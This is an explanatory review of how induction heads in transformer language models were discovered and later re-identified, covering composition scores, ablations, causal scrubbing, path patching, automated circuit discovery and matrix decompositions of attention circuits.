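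In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Nanda told AXRP that the article's description of a single kind of composition was "probably just wrong". He pointed to work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, where induction heads in a two-layer model did significantly better when they could match several recent tokens instead of one. Matching several tokens requires both Q-composition and K-composition. Nanda had not checked these results himself, and the Redwood researchers had trained a different model.

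A tensor diagram might have helped the team avoid the mistake. In a diagram, the trace of AB is a ring of two shapes that can be read from any starting point, so AB and BA have the same trace. The squared Frobenius norm of AB is a ring of four shapes, A, B, Bᵀ and Aᵀ, in which the column line of A joins the row line of B. In the ring for BA, the row line of A joins the column line of B, so changing the starting point can't turn one ring into the other. The article's ⊗ notation didn't help prevent the mistake because the code used ordinary matrix products.

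### Testing the mechanism

The team tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowledge of which words usually go together is useless on such a sequence, so a head that relied on it should fail. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token. For its plots, the team multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the position the head attended to. Otherwise the plots would have given too much prominence to the start token, which heads attend to when they have nothing to copy.

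The random-token test shows what the heads do, but more than one mechanism could produce that behavior. Models that keep position information in the residual stream, for instance, can form induction heads in a second way. Elhage and colleagues therefore also examined the weights. If their explanation is right, an induction head's OV circuit should copy tokens, and the matrix W in the term Id ⊗ A ⊗ W should match tokens with themselves. They applied the eigenvalue measure from the one-layer analysis to both matrices and plotted every head as a point. All the induction heads were in the corner where both matrices have strongly positive eigenvalues.

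They considered whether this was circular, since they had picked out the heads by their high K-composition. They answered that a large K-composition term need not be positive. This is right, even for the faulty score, because replacing W with −W leaves every norm unchanged and reverses the sign of every eigenvalue. A head that avoided matching tokens would have scored just as high, so the positive eigenvalues are additional evidence, though not proof.

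### Virtual attention heads

The team expanded the model's output in the same way. Write A₁ and W₁ for the pattern and OV circuit of a first-layer head, and A₂ and W₂ for those of a second-layer head. Then

```
X₂ = X₀ + A₁ X₀ W₁ᵀ + A₂ X₀ W₂ᵀ + A₂A₁ X₀ (W₂W₁)ᵀ
```

The last term comes from V-composition. In tensor notation it is A₂A₁ ⊗ W₂W₁, which has the same form as a single attention head, with A₂A₁ as its pattern and W₂W₁ as its OV circuit. The team called it a virtual attention head. If both real heads attend one token back, the virtual head attends two tokens back. The team often saw real heads that attend one token back, but not two, and suggested that virtual heads might already do this. A virtual head could also, in principle, attend to the subject of the previous clause.

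Virtual heads follow neatly from the mixed-product property, since composing two heads gives a term with the same form as a single head. K-composition doesn't simplify this way, because a softmax turns the attention scores into the attention pattern.

Virtual heads are also numerous. With twelve heads in each of two layers there are 144, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. No single matrix or activation in the model corresponds to one of them, so the team couldn't simply switch them off. Instead they removed paths according to the number of heads that each path passes through:

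1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Let each head compute its output and save it, but add zero to the residual stream. The predictions now come from the direct path alone.
3. Run it once more with the same patterns, this time adding the outputs saved in step 2, and save the new outputs. The predictions now include every path through a single head.
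4. Repeat, adding the outputs saved in step 3. The predictions now include the virtual heads as well.

The drop in prediction error from one run to the next measures the contribution of the paths added in the later run. The experiment depended on the expansion, which supplied the list of terms to remove, but the procedure consists of ordinary runs of the model and needs no tensors.

Paths through a single head mattered most by far, and those through the second layer mattered far more than those through the first. In the Stanford CS25 lecture, Olah said that the virtual heads together reduced prediction error by only about 0.3 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An improvement of 0.3 nats means giving the correct token about 35 per cent more probability on a typical prediction, but spread over 144 virtual heads it comes to about 0.002 nats each, so studying any one of them would explain very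 little. Elhage and colleagues concentrated on single heads in the second layer, though they speculated that virtual heads may matter more in larger models.

The result is consistent with K-composition because the saved attention patterns already include the previous-token head's effect on the induction heads, and every run after the first reuses them. An induction head therefore counts as a single-head path in this test, even though it couldn't work without the head below it.

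### Which came first

In the contribution statement, Elhage and colleagues credit Olah with the framework's foundational ideas and with discovering induction heads, but give no dates for either. They also credit Nanda with greatly improving their thinking about how heads compose. Olah and Nanda analysed the article's small models, but relied heavily on earlier experiments, many of them by Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson.

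In the article, the composition diagram comes before any description of what induction heads do. The team also wrote that they originally looked at these heads because their K-composition was unusually high. If that statement describes the original discovery, it is the best evidence that the algebra led to it, since nobody would compute the size of W_QK W_OV without first thinking about how one head's output enters another head's keys. But it may only describe how they analysed this particular model, after they already knew about induction heads. If the published diagram led them to the heads, they also had some luck, because the error in the code had turned a general measure of composition into something close to an induction detector.

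Olah gave a different order in the Stanford CS25 lecture, before the article came out. The lecture began with a puzzle about why models suddenly become much better, early in training, at using earlier text to predict later text. This jump occurs in two-layer models but not in one-layer models, which was Olah's reason for studying both. The equations came next, then the ablation, which pointed to the second layer. Olah then showed the expanded formula for the attention scores and said that one could try to understand the heads through it or just look at what they attend to. Olah did the latter, running a head that the eigenvalues had marked as copying on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The name "Dursley" splits into several tokens, and at each one the head attended to the token that had followed it the last time.

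In the lecture's version, the algebra narrowed the search and an attention plot revealed the pattern. But Olah arranged the lecture for an audience, so he may have first seen the pattern in quite a different way.

Nanda joined Anthropic after the discovery and told AXRP that he couldn't speak to its history. He guessed that induction heads were easy to spot because they are so useful to the model and look so distinctive. If a passage repeats after 100 tokens, every token in the second copy attends 99 tokens back, which makes a diagonal stripe in a plot of the attention pattern. Nanda also said that he had named Q-, K- and V-composition, so the names came after the discovery and can't have guided it. Olah could still have had the idea of composition before it had a name.

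The lecture shows that the team had noticed the sudden improvement during training by the time it published the 2021 article. The article does not discuss it, apparently because of how the team divided up its material. The team had also recorded informal videos about its work, which Transformer Circuits Thread's *Transformer Circuit Videos* describes as early-stage thinking that the article partly superseded. In a comment under *transformer circuits*, a forum post about the release, a team member explained that the article covered roughly the first half of the videos and that a second paper would cover the jump in training.

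The second paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), gives the frankest account of how the idea took shape. The team admitted that their original definition was somewhat vague. They had found a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and called the heads in that cluster induction heads. This sounds more like a gradual process using both plots and algebra than a deduction from the K-composition term.

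So Olah discovered the heads, and by the time of the lecture the team also had the expansion and knew about the sudden change in training. None of these accounts establishes whether Olah saw the attention pattern before writing down the term that explains it. Later work shows only that people who know what to look for can find induction heads by looking at plots. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, researchers began by identifying their induction heads from the attention patterns of second-layer heads on text with repeats.

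### Verdict: explanatory use

It is unclear whether the team saw an attention pattern or an equation first. Olah's lecture and the visibility of the stripe make the attention pattern seem more likely, but the article's remark about K-composition suggests the equation came first.

The formalism supplied the ⊗ notation, the mixed-product property for the output and a six-index tensor for the attention scores. The composition scores and eigenvalue tests used ordinary matrix products. In matrix notation, the four terms of the attention scores follow in one step from X₁ = X₀ + A X₀ W_OVᵀ, and the derivation of the virtual heads is just as short. The formalism therefore does not count as being in working use here, even if Olah did start from the formula.

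The expansion did more here than in the one-layer case. It separated K-composition from the other ways heads can interact, identified W as the matrix whose eigenvalues the team should check, and made it possible to measure the virtual heads. The article also writes the mechanism in tensor form, as Id ⊗ A ⊗ W. This helps explain the mechanism, but the matrix version conveys the same content. Other researchers have since identified induction heads from their behaviour alone, but they already had this account of what the heads do.

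## Induction heads identified again without tensor notation

Anthropic's own team was the first to identify induction heads without expanding any attention scores. The 2021 eigenvalue analysis becomes much more complicated in large models with MLP layers. For the 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues wanted to study models with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, so they defined the heads by their behaviour instead.

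### Two scores on random text

The definition formalizes the 2021 test, which used repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed earlier copies of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the score of the token it attends to (copying).

Olsson and colleagues measured prefix matching by repeating 25 random tokens four times and averaging the attention a head gave to the tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token. They measured copying by converting the head's output directly into next-token scores and calculating how much of the total increase went to the attended token. Neither measurement uses the weights of earlier heads, so they don't show how a head finds the right position.

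The tensor term from 2021 did survive in one place, as a check on the new test. For every head in the small attention-only models, the team took the matrix W from the term Id ⊗ A ⊗ W, once for each earlier head k. They added these matrices together, weighting each by p_k, a measure of how consistently head k attends to the previous token, and took the trace:

```
trace( Σ_k p_k W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^k W_E )
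```

The trace is an ordinary matrix calculation. It equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so a large positive value means that the head tends to match a token with an earlier copy of itself. The trace correlated well with the prefix-matching score, which is good evidence that this behavioural test detects the known circuit in small models without MLPs, though the check can't be applied to larger models.

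The behavioural test was easy for others to use. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, reported likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. Researchers still use versions of the test. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that uses 50 random tokens, repeated once. It always classifies heads scoring above 0.3 as induction heads and never those scoring below 0.1. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the highest scores in eight small open models range from 0.869 to 0.978, compared with about 0.011 expected for a random head. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tracks the scores as models with 3 billion parameters train. When the researchers deepened a model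 partway through training by copying its layers, most of the strongest induction heads at the end of training descended from ones that had formed early.

### A sudden change during training

Olsson and colleagues also used the behavioural scores to track the heads as they formed, analysing copies of 34 models saved at many points in training. They measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th.

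In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed roughly constant. An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 50 per cent more probability. Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the change left a visible bump in the curve of overall prediction error. The team called the change a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. One-layer models had neither the bump nor induction heads.

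Two things that happen together may have a common cause. The team suggested one themselves: perhaps this is when a model learns to combine layers at all, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. They tried to separate these possibilities by changing the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

```
new k_j  =  s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}
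```

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer can do what normally takes a previous-token head and an induction head in separate layers. One-layer models with blended keys did go through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is strong evidence that shifting the keys is what small models were missing. The experiment follows directly from the idea of K-composition, but stating it requires only a weighted average of two vectors.

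The team also ran more than 50,000 ablations, each removing one attention head from a small model at some point in training. In attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Like the path-removal experiment of 2021, these ablations kept the original attention patterns, so they couldn't measure a previous-token head's contribution to the keys of an induction head.

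No ablations were run on the largest models, and the case that induction heads account for most of their in-context learning rested on correlations and analogy. MLP layers also make ablations harder to interpret. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the top induction head from the small model Pythia-70M changed a copying score by 1.41, but removing the MLP in the same layer changed it by 2.16.

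### How much the simple circuit explains

Redwood Research tested the published mechanism on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Its researchers identified two induction heads from their attention patterns, then used a method called causal scrubbing, which replaces the activity in connections hypothesized to be unimportant with activity from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict about as well as before.

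They measured prediction error after tokens for which induction is usually helpful. The intact model's error was 0.160, and running both induction heads entirely on unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The question was how much of this 0.053 gap would close when the heads received only the inputs that a given hypothesis calls important. The researchers tested queries, keys and values separately and then all at once:

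| What the induction heads can use | Queries | Keys | Values | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple two-head circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also a better account of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
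| Also some exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple circuit recovers only about a third of the benefit. Several first-layer heads attend to the current token and write a transformed copy of it, which the induction heads have learned to read, and this explains part of the gap. Matching several recent tokens, which Nanda had mentioned on AXRP, explains another part. Even the previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, where the tokenizer splits the apostrophe into two tokens, the head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I".

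In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood reported a different experiment, which replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones. The previous-token head was closer to the textbook version than the induction head was. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99 per cent of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attending only to exact one-token matches, or to the first token, preserved about 65 per cent, and allowing two-token matches added another 10 percentage points.

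*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) applied a stricter measure to the same kind of model. Causal scrubbing compares average errors, so a worse prediction on one token can cancel out a better one on another. Path patching adds up the size of every change, whatever its direction. By this measure, the simple circuit explained 28.2 per cent of the heads' effect, and the most detailed version explained 73.5 per cent.

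Some of the shortfall came from a head that also attended to words that tend to recur, regardless of what came before them, and raised their scores. The researchers called this "parroting". It involves copying without prefix matching, so describing the head as an induction head leaves out part of what it does.

Path patching also shows what can remain of path expansion without any tensor products. Suppose that a network has two layers, f₀ and f₁, each adding its output to a residual stream. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give every path its own copy of the input:

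```
f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ )  +  f₀(x₁)  +  x₀
```

If all four copies are the same text, this is the original network. Replacing only x₃ with another text tests the path that goes through both layers. Nothing has to be multiplied out, so f₀ and f₁ can be nonlinear, and the method works for MLP layers, where the ⊗ expansion fails. The paper cites 2016 work on residual networks for the idea of treating a residual network as a collection of paths.

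### Automating the search

In the experiments so far, researchers decided which connections to test. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC. It represents the model as a graph of heads and connections and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the original activity with activity from a corrupted text and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is smaller than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

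Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on induction in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and 305 connections in its graph. A typical prompt was "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", for which the model should predict "ley". They checked results on other tasks against circuits that people had already worked out by hand, but for induction they measured how well the reduced circuit reproduced the full model's predictions and how few connections it needed. ACDC did slightly better than two rival methods once the circuits had more than about 20 connections. All three also matched the trained model much more closely than a version with scrambled weights, so they were picking up something that the model had learned.

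Of the later work, this comes closest to finding the circuit without prior knowledge of its location, but it still relied on the researchers' choices. They selected 40 passages that contained repeated pairs of tokens, and scored the model only on its predictions of the second token when a pair recurred. They split heads into queries, keys and values, and drew connections between layers in the way Elhage and colleagues had introduced. For induction, the results also depended on the order in which the algorithm visited the heads.

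In a toy model where either of two heads was enough to produce the output, ACDC deleted one and kept the other. This weakness could matter for models with several induction heads. Even when ACDC finds the right connections, a person still has to work out what passes along them. Conmy and colleagues present the algorithm as automating one step in a longer process that starts with someone noticing a behaviour worth explaining.

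### Weights as stored pairs

A team at Meta and the Flatiron Institute asked a different question, which was how training produces the circuit in the first place. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, treat a weight matrix as an associative memory, a store of paired vectors:

```
W = Σ α_ij v_j u_iᵀ
```

If the vectors u_i have length one and are perpendicular to each other, multiplying W by u_i returns the vectors v_j paired with it, each weighted by α_ij. Random high-dimensional vectors are close enough to perpendicular for this to work. In 128 dimensions, which the team mostly used, two random vectors typically overlap by about 0.09.

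Written this way, the induction circuit needs three memories. Here p_t is the vector for position t, e_k is the embedding of token k, and u_k is the output vector that raises token k's score. M is the OV circuit of the first-layer head, and V is the value matrix of the second-layer head.

```
first-layer attention      Σ_t  p_t p_{t−1}ᵀ
second-layer attention     Σ_k  e_k (M e_k)ᵀ
second-layer output        Σ_k  u_k (V e_k)ᵀ
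```

The top line pairs each position with the one before it, which gives a previous-token head. The middle line pairs each token with the version of itself that the first-layer head writes. The last line turns the attended token into a prediction of that token.

The middle line connects this account to the tensor term of 2021. Take a current token a and a key that holds the transformed copy of token b. The attention score is

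```
e_aᵀ [ Σ_k e_k (M e_k)ᵀ ] M e_b  =  Σ_k (e_aᵀ e_k) (M e_k)ᵀ (M e_b)
```

The factor e_aᵀ e_k is zero unless k is a, and the remaining product is close to zero unless b is also a. The score is therefore about 1 when the two tokens are the same and about 0 otherwise, which means the matrix W in Id ⊗ A ⊗ W is approximately the identity. The identity's eigenvalues are all 1, so W passes the eigenvalue test that Elhage and colleagues used.

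Bietti and colleagues wrote everything in ordinary matrix notation. One could still call theirs a tensor account, since an outer product v uᵀ has the same entries as v ⊗ u. However, they used products of vectors to describe what a weight matrix stores, while the 2021 article used products of matrices to describe how a head acts on a text.

They generated sequences of characters with statistics taken from Shakespeare. Within a sequence, each trigger character was always followed by the same character, which was chosen anew for each sequence, so the model could learn the pairing only from context. Two-layer models predicted the following characters with over 99 per cent accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95 per cent when they varied. One-layer models reached about 55 per cent.

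The team then simplified the model to watch each memory form. The output memory formed first, then the second-layer attention memory, then the first-layer one. At the start, attention is spread evenly over the text, but the right answer is always somewhere in that text, which is enough signal for the output memory to form. After that, paying more attention to the right position improves the predictions, so the attention memories can form too. The team also proved that, in an idealised setting, three successive steps of gradient descent are enough to build the whole circuit.

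Outer products contributed more to this work than the ⊗ notation had in 2021. The gradient that updates a weight matrix is a sum of outer products, so training can store pairs of vectors in the matrix. But Bietti and colleagues took the induction head circuit from the two Anthropic papers, and their own discovery was how a model could learn it.

Many analyses assume that attention picks out only exact matches, so an induction head just counts what followed earlier copies of the current token. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) relaxes this assumption and shows that with softer attention the same circuit behaves like the smoothing methods of older language models, which also give some weight to shorter matches and to continuations that have not yet appeared. This fits with Redwood's finding that exact one-token matching is too strict a description.

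### What researchers had seen before 2021

Previous-token heads, which make up half of the circuit, were already familiar. Olsson and colleagues describe it as widely accepted that many transformers contain them, and cite two studies from 2019. One examined BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, and the other examined specialised attention heads more generally.

They cite nothing comparable for the other half. The nearest precedents they mention are translation and speech recognition models, some from as early as 2014, that attend to the word or sound they are about to translate or transcribe. They say they know of nothing as general as the behaviour they found. Copying would also have been hard to spot with the methods of the earlier attention studies, since a plot of where a head attends doesn't show which tokens it makes more likely.

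This history offers some evidence that the 2021 framework helped researchers find induction heads. Tools for displaying attention patterns had existed since 2017, and an induction head leaves a conspicuous stripe on repeated text, yet no description of one seems to have been published before 2021. A theory in which one head's output could become part of another head's key may have helped. But Anthropic also had small models trained for the purpose, a year to study them and a jump in performance to explain, and we can't tell from the record how much each of these advantages contributed.

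### One name, two definitions

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a forum post by someone who had spent six months doing research at Redwood, points out that Anthropic defined induction heads in two ways. The 2021 article describes a mechanism, in which one head supplies the keys for another, while the 2022 paper describes a behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head with the mechanism will show the behaviour, but other heads can show it too, so it matters which of the two the later teams found again.

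In GPT-2, for example, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of induction heads that work by a kind of arithmetic on positions. In the text "Doctor Gigamuru slept Doctor", with the start token at position 1, an earlier head attends from the second "Doctor" to the first and copies its position, 2. The induction head then adds one and attends to "Gigamuru" at position 3. This uses Q-composition, so the relevant term is A ⊗ Id ⊗ W instead of the K-composition term, Id ⊗ A ⊗ W. The two kinds of head can get exactly the same score on random tokens.

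A model can reproduce repeated text with few induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component. These models reproduce repeated random text better than ordinary models do, but only 4 of their heads pass the induction test, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models tested on sequences of the same length.

The scores are also a poor guide to what a head does on real text. In Anthropic's 40-layer model, one head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 matched a sentence across its English, French and German versions, attending to the word that should come next even when the word order differed. Another head, given made-up lines such as "June grape" and "blue pear", put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. The forum post suggests that heads like these may do complicated work on ordinary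 text and use induction on random tokens because no other pattern is available. It also reports that some heads in GPT-2 small depend heavily on distant context but score low on the induction test.

Many current procedures apply only the first half of the behavioural definition, measuring where a head attends but not whether it copies. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads in the Pythia models to the training examples that produced them, reports worse results with an attention-only score than with one that covers the whole head.

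Textbook accounts tend to merge the two definitions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits the 2022 paper with the discovery but defines an induction head as a circuit of at least two heads and explains it by K-composition, which dates from 2021. A reader could easily conclude from this that researchers have traced the circuit in large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) more carefully notes that the mechanism becomes more complex as models gain layers and MLPs.

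"Rediscovery" can mean different things. Lieberum found the behaviour in new models, which doesn't establish that they contain the 2021 circuit. Redwood, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and Conmy and colleagues tested the circuit's connections directly, but all in two-layer attention-only models similar to those in which Anthropic first described them. Bietti and colleagues saw the circuit form in models they trained on new data, using a task they had designed to require it.

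### Verdict: restatement

The 2022 work began with a plot of a two-layer model's training curve. According to the paper's contribution statement, Olah noticed the bump in the curve, had the idea of checking which predictions had changed most, and made the connection to in-context learning.

The later work uses tensor notation in only one step, checking the prefix-matching score against Id ⊗ A ⊗ W, which amounts to computing the trace of a matrix product. The ablations, causal scrubbing and automated search all change a model's activations and measure the effect on its predictions.

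Several teams have identified induction heads without the formalism, but all of them knew the 2021 account or the 2022 definition that came out of it. Their success shows that researchers can detect these heads and test how they work without tensor products. It is much weaker evidence that someone would have found the circuit as early without Anthropic's framework, since no team has yet found it independently.

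## Attention circuits in larger models found by matrix decomposition

Multiplying out all the attention weights becomes impractical soon after two layers. In GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, 132 earlier heads add their outputs to the vectors that a last-layer head reads. Even without the MLP layers, each side of that head's attention score has 13¹¹ routes, or about 1.8 trillion. Researchers studying models of this size kept the products W_QK and W_OV but stopped trying to list every route. Some split each matrix into simpler pieces, and others split the vectors that the matrices act on.

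### Splitting a matrix

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which reads one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. For example:

```
| 6  4 |     | 5  5 |     |  1  -1 |
| 4  6 |  =  | 5  5 |  +  | -1   1 |
```

The first piece alone turns the input (1, 1) into (10, 10), and the second alone turns (1, −1) into (2, −2). The scaling factors, 10 and 2, are the singular values, and the directions are the singular vectors. The input directions are always perpendicular, and so are the output directions. In GPT-2, a head's OV circuit has at most 64 pieces because its value vectors have 64 numbers.

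In 2022, two researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tested whether such pieces mean anything in the 24-layer GPT-2 medium. They converted the singular vectors of OV circuits and MLP weights into token scores and listed the highest-scoring tokens. Many lists had an obvious theme, while lists from random matrices had none. In one late head, the two ends of a single direction corresponded to fire and ice.

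The researchers labelled 960 MLP directions by hand, then had GPT-3 label directions in three sizes of GPT-2. GPT-3 labelled roughly 70 to 80 per cent as interpretable. That figure is probably too high, because GPT-3 tended to give themes to lists that had none, and a second prompt to check its answers only partly fixed this. The hand labels also showed fewer themes among the weaker directions, a decline that did not appear in GPT-3's labels.

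Singular vectors are also poorly defined when their singular values are nearly equal. If both values in the example were 10, the matrix would multiply everything by 10, and any two perpendicular directions would work equally well as singular vectors.

In a prompt that called for the word "fire", deleting the fire direction lowered the word's probability more than deleting other directions did. But a single deletion was rarely enough to change the model's overall behaviour. The method also worked much less well on QK circuits, and lists of words can't show which heads work together.

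### Why scores for whole heads were noisy

In *Talking Heads* (2024), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick used the same decomposition to look for connections between heads. They studied sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already used path patching to trace a circuit of 26 heads for this task. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Inhibition heads use this information to reduce the mover heads' attention to "John", and the mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

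Merullo and colleagues tested the composition score from 2021 on connections they already knew about. The score would not have found these connections, because pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

For example, suppose the matrix above is the OV circuit of an earlier head, and a later head's queries read only the direction (1, −1). The whole-matrix composition score is then 2/√104, or about 0.2, because most of the earlier head's norm comes from the strong piece, which the later head does not read. Scoring the pieces separately gives 0 for the strong piece and 1 for the weak one.

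In GPT-2 small the difference was almost as clear. The composition score between one piece of an inhibition head and a mover head was five standard deviations above the average for that inhibition head's pieces. A duplicate-token head connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two pieces. Merullo and colleagues call these low-dimensional connections communication channels, a term from Elhage and colleagues.

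The important pieces of the inhibition heads were not those with the largest singular values. Merullo and colleagues measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". This difference averaged 0.7. It fell to 0.3 when they kept only the best-connected piece of each inhibition head, and to 0.04 when they kept only the piece with the largest singular value. Compressing these heads in the usual way, by keeping the largest singular values, could therefore lose the channel.

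### Changing what the channel carries

Deleting the best-connected piece from a single inhibition head generally reduced inhibition by 7 to 14 per cent, though for one of the four heads it made little difference. Merullo and colleagues learned more by setting a head's output to different points along the channel's one direction, which showed that the channel carries a name's position in the sentence rather than the name itself. Towards one end, the mover head avoided whichever name came first, and towards the other end it avoided whichever came second.

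Changing activity along a chosen direction can give misleading results, because it may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, the team swapped the channel's contents between sentences with opposite answers. This removed 97.5 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name and changed its answer 35 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose. The comparison is good evidence that the model uses the channel, which came from the weights.

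The team then tried a harder task, in which a prompt lists between 3 and 20 objects and repeats all but one, and the model has to supply the missing object. They tested a grid of 9,261 points in the space defined by one direction from each of three inhibition heads. The space divided into regions, each of which made the mover head attend to a different position in the list. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up, which may explain why the model handles long lists badly.

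Setting the channel to the right region raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent for three objects. For eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51 per cent, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The experiment shows that the channel helps control which object the model selects. But the researchers had to know the position of the correct answer to choose the region, so this isn't a way to repair the model.

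### The missing induction circuit

The method failed on the induction circuit, the best-known attention circuit. Merullo and colleagues looked at K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head in GPT-2 small, and no single component stood out. This is probably because the connection has to carry the identity of any of 50,257 tokens, which takes many directions, whereas indicating whether a name came first or second takes only one.

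Results from a different measure fit this explanation. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares the whole 64-dimensional space that one head writes to with the space that another head reads from. Its measure sums the squared cosines of the angles between the two spaces, so it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 64 for complete overlap and counts every direction equally, regardless of strength.

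In a two-layer model, the new measure was large between the top induction head and each of two previous-token heads, and small for all other pairs. The composition score was large for only one of those two pairs. In GPT-2 small, the new measure also linked previous-token heads to induction heads, although one of these previous-token heads also scored highly with many other heads.

Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures gave similar rankings, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, which a researcher would want to examine first, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19.

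### Which pieces a head uses on a given text

Scores computed from weights alone can't show which of a head's 64 pieces matter for a particular sentence. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, criticised *Talking Heads* for relying mostly on such scores and for choosing one or two pieces by hand. They decomposed W_QK instead and calculated how much each piece added to the attention score on 256 prompts about names. Usually 20 or fewer pieces accounted for the score, often just two or three.

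These low counts depend partly on how Franco and Crovella define noise. They discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. This set includes every negative term, so even a term that strongly reduces the head's attention to a token counts as noise.

Merullo and colleagues could not compute query and key scores for models with rotary position embeddings. These embeddings rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so no single matrix W_QK acts on the unrotated vectors. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) solved this by applying suitable rotations to the token vectors first, so that one matrix per head is enough. The paper also measured each piece's effect after the softmax, which accounts for competition between tokens.

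For the name task, this cut the average circuit in Google's Gemma-2 2B to 87 components, from 688 with the earlier version of the method. Most connections used only one singular direction. The researchers then had a language model describe what each connection carries, and tested whether the description fitted relevant text better than random text. The description passed this test for 63 per cent of connections in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. The largest model had the lowest rate, but three models with different designs are too few to establish a trend.

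### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Anthropic returned to attention scores in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) and split them differently, leaving W_QK whole and decomposing the vectors on either side of it. The paper used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it.

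Suppose that the vector at the query position is a sum of features f_i with strengths a_i, and the vector at the key position is a sum of features g_j with strengths b_j. Leaving out bias terms and whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, the attention score before the softmax is

```
x_qᵀ W_QK x_k  =  Σ_i Σ_j  a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j)
```

The score is bilinear (linear in each of the two vectors), so it splits exactly into one term per pair of features.

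One of their examples is a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, continues with "Sue". Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. On the query side, a "Mary" feature has strength 2 and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature has strength 1. On the key side, at "Sue", a "token after Mary" feature has strength 1.5 and the aunt-or-uncle feature has strength 2. The last factor in each product is the interaction f_iᵀ W_QK g_j:

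| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Query: aunt or uncle | 1 × 1.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 |

Nearly all of the total score of 9.4 comes from two separate facts, that "Sue" followed "Mary" earlier and that "Sue" is part of an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues saw the same pattern in the real model, where these two matching pairs contributed strongly and the mixed pairs did not.

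Anthropic's earlier method, which graphs how features influence each other, froze the attention patterns. For a text that introduces "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt", the graph showed that the model copied "Sally" but not why it attended to that name. The pairs showed that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to aunts' and uncles' names in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on the key side, only within these heads' QK circuits, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunt names.

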